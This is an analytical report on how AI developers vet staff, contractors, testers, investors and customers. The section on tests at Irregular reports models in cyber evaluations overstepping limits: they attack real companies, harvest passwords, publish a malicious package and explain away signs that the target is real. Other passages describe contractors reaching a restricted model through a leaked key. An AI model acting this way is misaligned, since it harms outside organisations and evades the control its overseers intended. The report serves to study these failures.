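The State of AI, a website, cites a 2022 review of hiring research in which the correlation between interview ratings and later job performance was 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Neither figure measures how well interviews predict loyalty. Interviewers get most of the benefit of structure by asking everyone the same questions and scoring the answers on a fixed scale, but a fixed list of questions makes it easier to coach candidates. A former employee told Axios that Anthropic's questions are suggested rather than fully scripted.

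MokaHR, which sells recruitment software, reports that Anthropic requires interviewers to have worked there for at least 30 days and to have completed training in its culture and values. Someone who joined a month ago could therefore be judging whether candidates fit the culture. MokaHR also suggests that the company's retention rate of 80 percent over two years shows that filtering for belief in the mission works. But rising share values also give employees good reason to stay, as does the company's growing power for those who want influence.

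A company could test its culture interview by paying actors to apply. All of them would privately have the same selfish motive, but only half would get professional coaching. If the coached actors passed much more often, the company would know that the interview was partly measuring preparation.

Even if every successful candidate is sincere, the interview may select for people who think alike. For example, if nearly everyone believes their company is more responsible than its rivals, they may too readily accept a security shortcut that helps it stay ahead. They may also be slow to suspect a colleague who talks about the mission as they do.

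Anthropic tries to hire people who can disagree. Boris Cherny, who created its coding tool Claude Code, wants recruits with little ego who will say "I'm probably wrong" and drop an idea, according to Fortune (2026). But someone who thinks nobody should build AI systems like Anthropic's is unlikely to apply, and much of the narrowing of opinion therefore happens before any interview.

### Safety resignations

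Critics can also leave after joining. In April 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling very advanced AI, resigned the next month and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril and describing how hard it was to let values govern actions.

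Public accounts of why staff left come from people who chose to explain themselves. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after Vox reported on them, but others who left before then may have had the same reasons and said nothing.

Resignations change some teams much more than they change the company as a whole. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI staff focused on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16. That hardly affects average opinion in a company of a little over 1,000 people. But it nearly halved a group whose job included finding fault with the company's plans, so managers would have heard noticeably fewer objections.

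Rapid hiring affects the mix of views in a workforce more than departures do. Suppose a fifth of a company's 1,000 employees are strong critics of its approach to safety. If 40 percent of the critics and 10 percent of the others leave in a year, the critics' share falls from 20 percent to about 14. If the company then hires 1,160 people to reach 2,000, the critics' share falls further, to about 9 percent, if 5 percent of the recruits are critics, but returns to about 20 percent if a quarter of them are.

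Critics who leave may also strengthen another company. When Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI's workforce became slightly less critical and Anthropic gained an experienced safety researcher. If many people make the same choice, developers will differ more from one another, and the least cautious company will have the fewest people inclined to object.

### Pacing the Frontier

Many employees with strong concerns about AI have stayed at their companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that AI could soon start to improve faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,171 signatures at first, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324.

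The letter shows that employees can publicly express worry about AI without resigning. Some went well beyond the agreed text in their personal comments. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Leike, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, signed as an Anthropic employee.

The letter is weaker evidence that employees will oppose their own bosses, because so many of the bosses signed it, including Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI says it agrees the world may need to pace AI development, and that Anthropic welcomes the "broad agreement". The signers did not ask any company to stop anything now. The Decoder's *Frontier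 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signer, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, relays a count by Andrew Trask, who searched the list of signatories and took staff totals from LinkedIn. By his count, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's higher rate could be because it attracted and selected people who worry about AI, or because people sign more readily after their chief executive has done so.

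The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably smaller than it looks. LinkedIn's total for OpenAI is 10,473, well above the 8,000 staff the company reportedly planned to have by the end of the year. If the true number in July was between 4,500, the March figure, and 8,000, the 350 signers were between 4.4 and 7.8 percent of OpenAI's staff.

An earlier letter is better evidence of dissent. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of their AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* says that both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up an arrangement that Anthropic had refused. The signers were therefore objecting to something their own employers might soon do. OpenAI employees also spent years warning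 executives about weak security rather than simply leaving.

On this evidence, safety resignations have not silenced the workforce, though they may have weakened particular teams. To learn more, a company could run the same anonymous survey every year and compare the earlier answers of people who later left with those of people who stayed. The company would have to keep the answers away from its security investigators. Disgruntled employees do sometimes become spies, but a company that treated every complaint as a warning sign would teach its staff not to complain, and might drive out the employees most likely to report a real threat.

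### Founders

Founders select themselves and don't go through a hiring process. Nobody at Anthropic could have rejected its founders in a culture interview, because they started the company and its culture. Someone who mainly wants power and can find funding can avoid every screen in the worked example by founding a company.

Most founders of AI companies were already convinced that the technology would matter enormously and that they should help build it. They may also be very concerned about safety. But as a result of this self-selection, people who would rather nobody built such systems are almost entirely absent from the group that decides how to build them.

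Founders leave a public record, which is more informative than an interview answer. Axios notes that Dario Amodei is on track to become one of the world's richest people and has repeatedly pledged to give away 80 percent of his wealth. His company, Anthropic, lost government contracts when it refused to let the US military use its technology without restrictions, and it limited access to Mythos over safety concerns. Both decisions seem to put the mission before money, but it is unclear whether they left Anthropic worse off overall. Its Claude app topped the US download charts after the dispute with the military.

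## Contractors and outside testers

A developer's culture interviews and reference checks cover only its own applicants. People who rate a model's answers for a staffing agency or maintain servers for a cloud company applied to those firms instead, and the developer may never learn their names.

### Vetting by proxy

A developer that vets by proxy checks a firm and relies on that firm to check its own staff. The developer might look at who owns the firm, where its people work, what breaches it has had and how it screens recruits. After they sign a contract, the firm decides whom to put on the job and may hire subcontractors. For example, a data-labelling firm that needs Portuguese speakers might go to an agency in Lisbon, which might pay another company to run its background checks.

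The developer uses contracts to pass its standards down this chain. If it wants an identity check on everybody who uses an unreleased model, it puts that in its contract with the labelling firm, along with a "flow-down" clause, which obliges the firm to put the same requirement in its contracts with subcontractors. The developer may also insist on approving each subcontractor and on hearing about any breach within a day or two. But it usually has no contract with the agency in Lisbon, so if the agency skips the identity checks, the developer has to complain to the labelling firm, which may not have known either.

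An audit right lets the developer check a contractor's vetting directly. For example, it could ask for proof that 50 workers each passed an identity check before they first logged in. The developer should pick the 50 at random, because the contractor could otherwise choose workers with the most complete records. Checking paperwork alone would not have exposed the skipped reviews at USIS, the American background-check contractor.

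Even from a good audit of a contractor's vetting, a developer learns more about the process than about the people. If the contractor removes names from the files to protect its workers' privacy, the developer can count the checks but can't tell whether someone it previously expelled for leaking has come back through another agency. The developer can partly address this by issuing every account itself, each to one named person, and keeping the list.

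### A three-link chain

Suppose the labelling firm, the agency and the background-check company are each sound 95 percent of the time, meaning that they do the checks they promised. The chance that all three are sound is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

About one such chain in seven therefore has a weak link, although each firm looks reliable by itself.

Multiplying the figures assumes that the links are independent, meaning that one firm being sound doesn't make the others any more or less likely to be sound. But careful firms probably choose careful subcontractors. All three firms would be sound 95 percent of the time if their failures always occurred together and 85 percent of the time if they never did, so for a single chain the assumption makes a difference of ten points at most.

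It matters much more for a developer with many contractors. With ten independent chains, the chance that all ten are sound is about 21 percent. If all ten ran through the same three firms, the chance would stay at 86 percent, but if one chain failed, all ten would.

By the same arithmetic, if audits halved the failure rate at all three firms, the chance that none of them fails would be about 93 percent. If the developer had the right to audit only the labelling firm, that chance would be 88 percent, only slightly higher than with no audits.

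### Three kinds of contractor

Data-labelling firms supply people who write, rate or correct the examples a model learns from. Expert-feedback firms do the same with doctors, programmers and other specialists. The table compares these firms with outside testers and with IT and cloud suppliers, which run the computers and software a developer uses.

| Contractor | Typical access | Usual checks | What the developer may not see |
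|---|---|---|---|
| Data-labelling and expert-feedback firms | Conversations with models, sometimes unreleased ones | The vendor's own screening, which varies widely | Who is behind each account |
| IT and cloud suppliers | Messages, code or the machines that hold weights | The supplier's own screening, plus security certificates | Which administrators can reach its data |
| Safety and security testers | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced | Direct dealings with a small firm, plus contract terms | How the tester has set up its equipment |

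A cloud supplier may have the deepest access, and the developer has the least power over it. A developer can drop a labelling agency within weeks, but not the company whose data centres it uses to train its models, so the developer will often have to settle for a certificate under a standard such as ISO 27001. The auditor who issues the certificate checks whether the supplier has a screening process and may sample records, but does not reinvestigate anyone. Technical limits can offer more protection. If the developer encrypts its stored weights and keeps the keys, a supplier's technician who copies a disk cannot use the weights on it.

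### Fifty thousand people and no filter

Workers at labelling firms each have less access, but there are far more of them. The best evidence on how the firms screen them comes from a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, as summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people used Anthropic's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, more than nine times Anthropic's staff in September 2026. If one in 1,000 were hostile, the rate assumed in earlier examples, that would be about 50 people.

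Outside vendors vetted the contractors and testers. Anthropic concluded that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable would-be weapon-makers it plans for. It said that such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026. It also said that a job in red-teaming, where people deliberately try to draw harmful answers from a model, would have been enough to get help from an unfiltered model.

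The screening mattered because the filters Anthropic normally runs to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon were off on the feedback platforms. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both the filters and the system that records suspicious conversations. The contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models over those 11 months, and most contractors could ask whatever they liked rather than just score a fixed list of answers.

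When Anthropic found the gap, it had a model search everything people had typed on the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that could have served either good or bad purposes, but nothing clearly concerning. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

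That is more reassuring about the ordinary labellers than about the red-teamers. By subtraction, there were about 378 flagged red-teaming conversations. If three of them had come from somebody with a real interest in weapons, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 22 percent chance of including any of the three. Even then, staff might not have recognised it, because red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous information.

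Anthropic's previous risk report, in February 2026, had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low". The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's vendors were unusually lax.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

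Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, the day it was announced. The story appeared two weeks later and relied on documents and one unnamed person. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration backed up the account.

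Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes a Bloomberg story about a group that used Mythos Preview without authorization. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and so already had permission to use some of them. The group then guessed where the new model was online from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier ones. Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with new models, not to cause damage. It asked Mythos Preview for harmless things, such as simple websites, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. It also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

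The naming pattern had leaked in a recent breach of a different contractor, Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that another hacking group had compromised, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including job candidates' personal details. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, and several groups of plaintiffs sued the start-up. Anthropic could have vetted every Mercor employee without learning that a tool Mercor used was compromised.

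Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported at the time that Anthropic had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

The August risk report probably describes the same incident. In April, an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a kind of password that lets software use a model. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was exposed for about two of them, without the filters for biological weapons. Two weeks also passed between the model's announcement and Bloomberg's story. Bloomberg's source described a guessed location rather than a stolen key, but the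 group may well have needed both.

Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It found that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data. It deserves credit for responding quickly, but it learned of the problem from outside the company, after the contractors had been using the models for weeks.

Better vetting of the contractor would probably not have prevented this. The contractor had a real name and a legitimate job, and curiosity about unreleased models is common among people who evaluate models. Narrower permissions would have helped more. If each contractor's account had worked only with the models in that person's current assignment, correctly guessing another model's location would not have given the contractor access to it.

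In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, blamed the leak on the number of people with access. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that thousands of people across about 40 approved companies could probably use the model, so a leak "was bound to happen". That may be right about the approved customers, but this leak came through a contractor. Lindner also took the leak as a sign that China already had access, but he offered no evidence.

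### The tests at Irregular

A partner can be loyal and still cause harm. Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up, tests whether unreleased models can carry out cyberattacks. It builds imitation company networks and tells a model to break in and find a hidden piece of text. In 2026, models in some of these tests attacked real organisations.

During cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The test machines were actually connected to the internet, which *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. In one test, the imaginary target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, collecting passwords and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In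 another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. OpenAI said that one of its models exploited a real website after a similar coincidence of names at Irregular (quoted in Willison, 2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model also compromised an outside organisation while Irregular was testing the model.

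None of the published accounts suggests that anyone at Irregular acted disloyally, so deeper checks on its employees would have changed nothing. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the clash of names to "human oversight". The company's engineers normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real business, but this website was little known. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, which may involve thousands of simulations.

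The incidents were also hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. An alarm that looks for signs of hacking is of little use in a hacking exercise because it goes off constantly. Staff screening has a milder form of the same false-positive problem.

Irregular's configuration was one cause of the incidents. Anthropic first described them as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had also read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Mythos 5 in particular kept explaining away plenty of signs that it was on the real internet. A developer that gives a tester such a model with reduced safeguards has to tell the tester how the model may behave, but Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed this behavior.

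Neither company noticed the incidents while the tests were running. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a different test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed anything either. According to a letter published by the office of US Representative Casar, nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic comes close to conceding this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which admits that the company's security drive earlier that year had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

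Irregular maintains that the disclosures all concern one underlying issue and are not materially separate incidents. A critic quoted by The Record replied that a shared root cause does not make them a single incident. For a developer choosing a tester, the shared cause is the more worrying fact, because three competitors relied on one firm, as in the example of ten chains that run through the same companies, and its mistake affected all of them. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular also lists Google as a customer.

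Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and then resumed them on new terms. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Tests should run without internet access unless they specifically need it, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The instructions to the model must specify the allowed targets, and a monitor must be able to stop a run that goes beyond them.

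Like the identity checks described earlier, these duties are passed down by contract or agreement, but they concern equipment and are much easier to verify than a person's loyalty. For example, before a test starts, the developer could have a harmless program inside the tester's network try to contact one of the developer's servers, which would receive a message only if the network wasn't sealed.

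### Who chooses the examiners

Keeping outsiders away from unreleased models would avoid most of these problems, but then nobody else could check a developer's claims about what its models can do. Anthropic says it also uses outside partners because they build more varied tests than it could alone and assess its models independently. It reports that testing by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, "materially improved the security of our systems", and it encourages other developers to work with them.

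A useful test requires more access than a customer gets, because a filter may hide a dangerous ability from anyone who tests only the filtered model. Security testers therefore receive versions with reduced safeguards, which gives developers good reason to vet the testers strictly.

A developer that vets its outside testers also chooses who evaluates it. Suppose it turns down a researcher because he has a business partner abroad, and he has also written that the company's last safety report was misleading. The security concern may be genuine, but outsiders can't see the vetting file, and other researchers may conclude that criticizing the company would lose them access. This can happen even if the developer rejects nobody unfairly, because the developer makes the decision.

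Commercial ties add to the problem, since the developers that testers such as Irregular examine are also their customers. Irregular said it timed its post-mortem to follow its customers' public statements, out of respect for their processes. There may have been good reasons to wait, such as letting the developers warn the victims first, but it meant the public heard from the developers before it heard from the company that tested them.

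Anthropic's agreement with METR, the non-profit evaluator, to investigate the incidents gives the examiner more freedom. METR can read transcripts from outside the period in question, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but it is not obliged to. Anthropic also chose METR itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. The Next Web reports that the trust had not asked for one by mid-August.

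One solution is to separate choosing a tester from vetting them for security. A government institute or an independent panel could choose the tester, and the developer could object only on security grounds, in writing, to someone who can see the evidence and overrule the objection. Developers could also publish how many proposed testers they rejected each year and for what kinds of reasons.

No AI developer decides who works at the UK AI Security Institute, which gives the government's testers some independence. But independence doesn't guarantee a safe test. In August 2026, the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an evaluation in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

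Developers can also reduce how much they have to trust outside testers. Most tests of a model's abilities require giving it questions and tasks and recording what it does. A tester can do this on the developer's own computers without holding the weights. A developer that provides access this way has much less reason to ask about a tester's business partners abroad, and would find it harder to use the answers as a pretext for refusing access.

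## Investors, customers and allied governments

A developer can usually replace an outside tester it doesn't trust, but it is much harder to turn down an investor offering half a billion dollars or a government that both buys and regulates its product. Such partners are also harder to vet than individuals.

A company can be harder to vet than an engineer because its ownership may run through several other entities. For example, it may belong to a holding company in Singapore, which belongs to a fund in the Cayman Islands with confidential investors. Whoever checks the company has to trace its ownership to named people or a government, and any owner along the way can decline to answer.

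Organisations can also change quickly. A takeover can put a customer that passed every check under new control, and an election can replace the officials who negotiated terms with a developer. A contract offers some protection if it requires the partner to report a change of ownership and lets the developer suspend access until it has vetted the new owner.

The biggest difference is bargaining power. A developer with three months of cash left may have to take money from the only investor making an offer, even if vetting turns up something worrying.

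It helps to ask what exactly the partner would gain.

| Gain | What the partner can do with it | How a developer can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | Get richer if the company does well | Only by refusing the investment |
| Information | Learn about finances, research plans and release dates | Provide financial reports but no seat in board meetings |
| Votes | Help choose directors or block a sale | Issue shares without votes |
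| Model access | Use a model that the public cannot | Approve each user and use, and keep the weights |
| Dependence | Threaten to withhold money, chips or orders | Have enough partners to lose any one of them |

Contracts can control votes, information and model access fairly well, but not the influence that comes from dependence. A company may still respond quickly to an investor with no vote and no model access if it will need that investor's money again next year.

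### FTX's stake in Anthropic

In April 2022, Anthropic, then barely a year old, announced that it had raised $580 million in a funding round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. About $500 million of that, or 86 percent, came from FTX and its sister trading firm.

A background check on Sam Bankman-Fried in spring 2022 would have described a celebrated businessman whose exchange, FTX, had the backing of well-known American venture funds. FTX collapsed that November. A year later, a jury convicted him of fraud after hearing that he had taken billions of dollars from FTX's customers, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Anthropic could have discovered the fraud only by tracing where the money he invested in it came from, and the few people who knew were hiding the fraud from FTX's own investors and lenders.

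FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, and Bankman-Fried did not join the board. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that Bankman-Fried had seemed enthusiastic about AI and concerned about safety, but that he had noticed enough red flags to insist on those terms. He said the truth turned out to be far worse than he had imagined. Bankman-Fried is now in prison, and hindsight may have affected Amodei's memory of his doubts. The share terms give his account some support, though a founder might also prefer to issue non-voting shares to an investor he trusted completely.

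The terms mattered again after FTX collapsed and the stake passed to the managers of its bankruptcy, whose job was to raise as much money as they could for creditors. If the shares had carried votes, whoever bought them would have gained those votes too.

In March 2024, the managers agreed to sell about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million. The largest buyer, at about $500 million, was a company owned by Mubadala, a state investment fund in Abu Dhabi. CNBC reported at the time that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national-security grounds, and that its founders could object to other buyers but did not plan to object to Mubadala. The managers sold the rest in June for about $450 million. A Gulf state therefore indirectly owned part of Anthropic more than a year before Amodei told his staff that the company would seek money from the Gulf.

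### Money from the Gulf

In a memo to employees that WIRED published in July 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators. He wasn't happy about it, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business to follow.

His main argument was that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He also distinguished between a share in the profits and control of the technology. He still opposed building very large AI data centres in the region, because an authoritarian government could then physically control the chips.

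The memo also contains a good argument against the policy. Amodei wrote that an investor who might join future rounds has some soft power, which makes its other requests harder to refuse. He worried that the largest sums might be available only with conditions. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without conditions and refusing if investors asked for more.

Qatar's state fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. In February 2026, MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that specialises in AI, was one of several co-leaders of a $30 billion round. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* lists GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, among the co-leaders of a $65 billion round later in 2026.

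Supporters of the investments can point out that OpenAI and xAI have also taken Gulf money, so if Anthropic refused it, the Gulf funds would still profit from AI and Anthropic would have less to spend than its rivals. This argument is persuasive only if the world is better off when Anthropic keeps up, and the staff of every developer probably believe this about their own company.

Opponents can reply that the same reasoning would also justify the next concession. If keeping up with rivals justifies taking the money, it might also justify building the data centre once a rival has built one. The staff who would have to refuse also depend on further funding.

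An investor's soft power depends mostly on how hard that investor would be to replace. If a fund offering $1.5 billion pulls out of a $30 billion round, the other investors need to contribute only about 5 percent more each. If the fund had offered $15 billion, they would have to double their contributions. A developer could cap in advance the share of any round that one government's funds may provide. A cap would be easier to keep to than a general promise to resist pressure from investors.

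Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). It now depends less on any single fund, but it has lost most of its ability to choose its investors, because anyone with a brokerage account can buy the shares.

The remaining protection lies in voting rights. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with five members, holds a special class of shares whose rights grow until it can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors. A hostile investor therefore could not take over the board just by buying ordinary shares. Befriending a trustee would be more effective, so the five trustees need more careful vetting than almost any shareholder.

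### Approving customers for restricted models

Vetting customers matters most for restricted models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give people who defend computer systems access to AI capabilities that the public cannot use.

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026 along with Claude Mythos Preview. It invited organisations including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to about 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several US agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic later gave government partners access too.

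A model that can find software flaws can help people exploit them as well as fix them. Anthropic therefore chose partners largely for the systems they maintain. This is easier to verify than good intentions, since anyone can confirm that Microsoft maintains Windows. Microsoft also has an obvious interest in fixing flaws in Windows before criminals find them.

Anthropic approves the organisation, but the organisation decides which of its staff will use the model. This is again vetting by proxy, through customers rather than contractors. Even a short list of partners can include many individuals, and one security chief estimated that thousands of people could use Mythos Preview. The list also protects the model only if there is no other way to reach it, and a contractor's permissions had already helped outsiders do so.

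OpenAI's approach relies more on checking individuals. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security workers verify their identity to use models for defensive work that the ordinary safeguards might block. A company can request access for a whole team, and researchers who need more permissive models can ask for an invitation. Approved users still may not steal data, make or spread malware, or test systems without permission. OpenAI also has a wider programme for defenders, called Daybreak.

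An identity check shows who someone is but not what they intend to do. A penetration tester, whom clients hire to break into their systems, could pass it honestly and then attack a former client. The check is still worth having because it lets OpenAI report a real person to the police and makes it harder for banned users to return under another name. It also lets in independent researchers who do valuable work but whom nobody would have invited to join Glasswing.

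Developers also have to limit how customers use their models, and they can enforce those limits only if they can see what customers are doing. OpenAI said in April 2026 that its more permissive cyber models might come with restrictions for customers who do not let it retain their data. This condition is reasonable but awkward for a hospital or a bank, which may have good reasons not to show its security weaknesses to an outside company.

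A developer could check some permissions automatically. For example, before a model attacks a website, the developer could require the customer to place a code on the site, which only someone who controls the site could do. This would not work for software that the customer downloads and tests on its own machines, and a flaw found there might also exist in thousands of other companies' systems.

### Anthropic's bar on Chinese-controlled companies

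Some customers are ineligible even for ordinary models. Anthropic did not sell its services in China, but Chinese companies could still buy them through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any organisation that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not serve, regardless of where the organisation operates.

Anthropic argued that such companies could face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude's answers to train competing models. An executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

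Even a simple percentage limit can be hard to apply to layers of ownership. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a customer in Germany. The Chinese company's share of the customer's profits is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, which is below the limit. But it controls the holding company, which controls the customer. A reviewer who multiplies the percentages would approve the customer, while one who checks who holds the majority at each step would refuse it.

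The rule can also miss control that doesn't come from majority ownership. If one shareholder has 40 percent and the other 60 percent is spread among hundreds of small investors, the largest shareholder will usually get its way. A lender might have the right to replace the chief executive without owning any of the company.

The bar will exclude some harmless firms, such as a Singapore games studio whose Chinese parent company has never asked it for anything. Anthropic accepts these false positives because the rule doesn't require it to judge anyone's motives. A rule based on ownership is also less unfair to individuals than one based on nationality, because a Chinese engineer who starts a company in Berlin with German investors can still be a customer.

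### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Nvidia sells the chips that most frontier models run on, and US law restricts exports of the best ones to China. Its trouble with one large customer shows how much a seller may need to learn about who will end up using its product.

That customer, Megaspeed, is a Singapore cloud company that buys computing equipment and rents it out. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces it to a Singapore unit that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors, created in 2023. By 2024, Megaspeed had committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia's processors over the next year. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* gives a later total of about $4.6 billion, based on Bloomberg's review of trade records, and reports that Megaspeed rented much of the equipment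 to the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation but has not charged the company, which says its business is lawful and complies with US export rules. US officials also suspect a former Megaspeed executive of working for Chinese intelligence. No court has made that finding, and China has called the accusation "groundless", according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

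On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. Anyone who wants to send them goods covered by US export controls now needs a licence, which officials will refuse by default.

Checking customers against government lists can miss risky buyers because official listings can come late. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month. The U.S. government added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months later.

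Nvidia acted long before the government did, but apparently only after investigators began asking questions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked publicly, "Did Nvidia know their client?" The readily available facts justified more questions. Megaspeed was a year old, with a Chinese parent and a leader little known in the industry, and it was ordering $2 billion of chips. Nvidia could have asked for the names of the customers who had agreed to rent that much computing power. However, Nvidia has disputed that Megaspeed had ties to China, and it isn't unusual for a new company to place a very large order during a boom.

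Even a full inspection of Megaspeed's data centres might not have settled the matter, because Chinese companies can benefit from a chip without receiving it. They can rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address this loophole, and that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Those location checks would help to catch smuggling, but a barred customer could still use a chip remotely without it being moved.

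The seven listings may include mistakes. One of the companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba unit, according to Bloomberg. Alibaba called Apex's inclusion "erroneous" and said the unit had never diverted restricted chips. Sellers also have to look beyond the exact names listed. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* notes that Megaspeed has operated under other names, including 7Road International.

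How much the listing will restrict Megaspeed is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on export controls, argued that it would have almost no effect on purchases of Nvidia's chips, most of which are made in Taiwan, because the department had left out a designation that extends the rules to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate US rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. If so, the gap mainly concerns less powerful chips.

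Sellers may also influence the officials who vet their customers. The New York Times reported that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and Democrats in Congress are investigating how much influence Nvidia had.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic vetted each other

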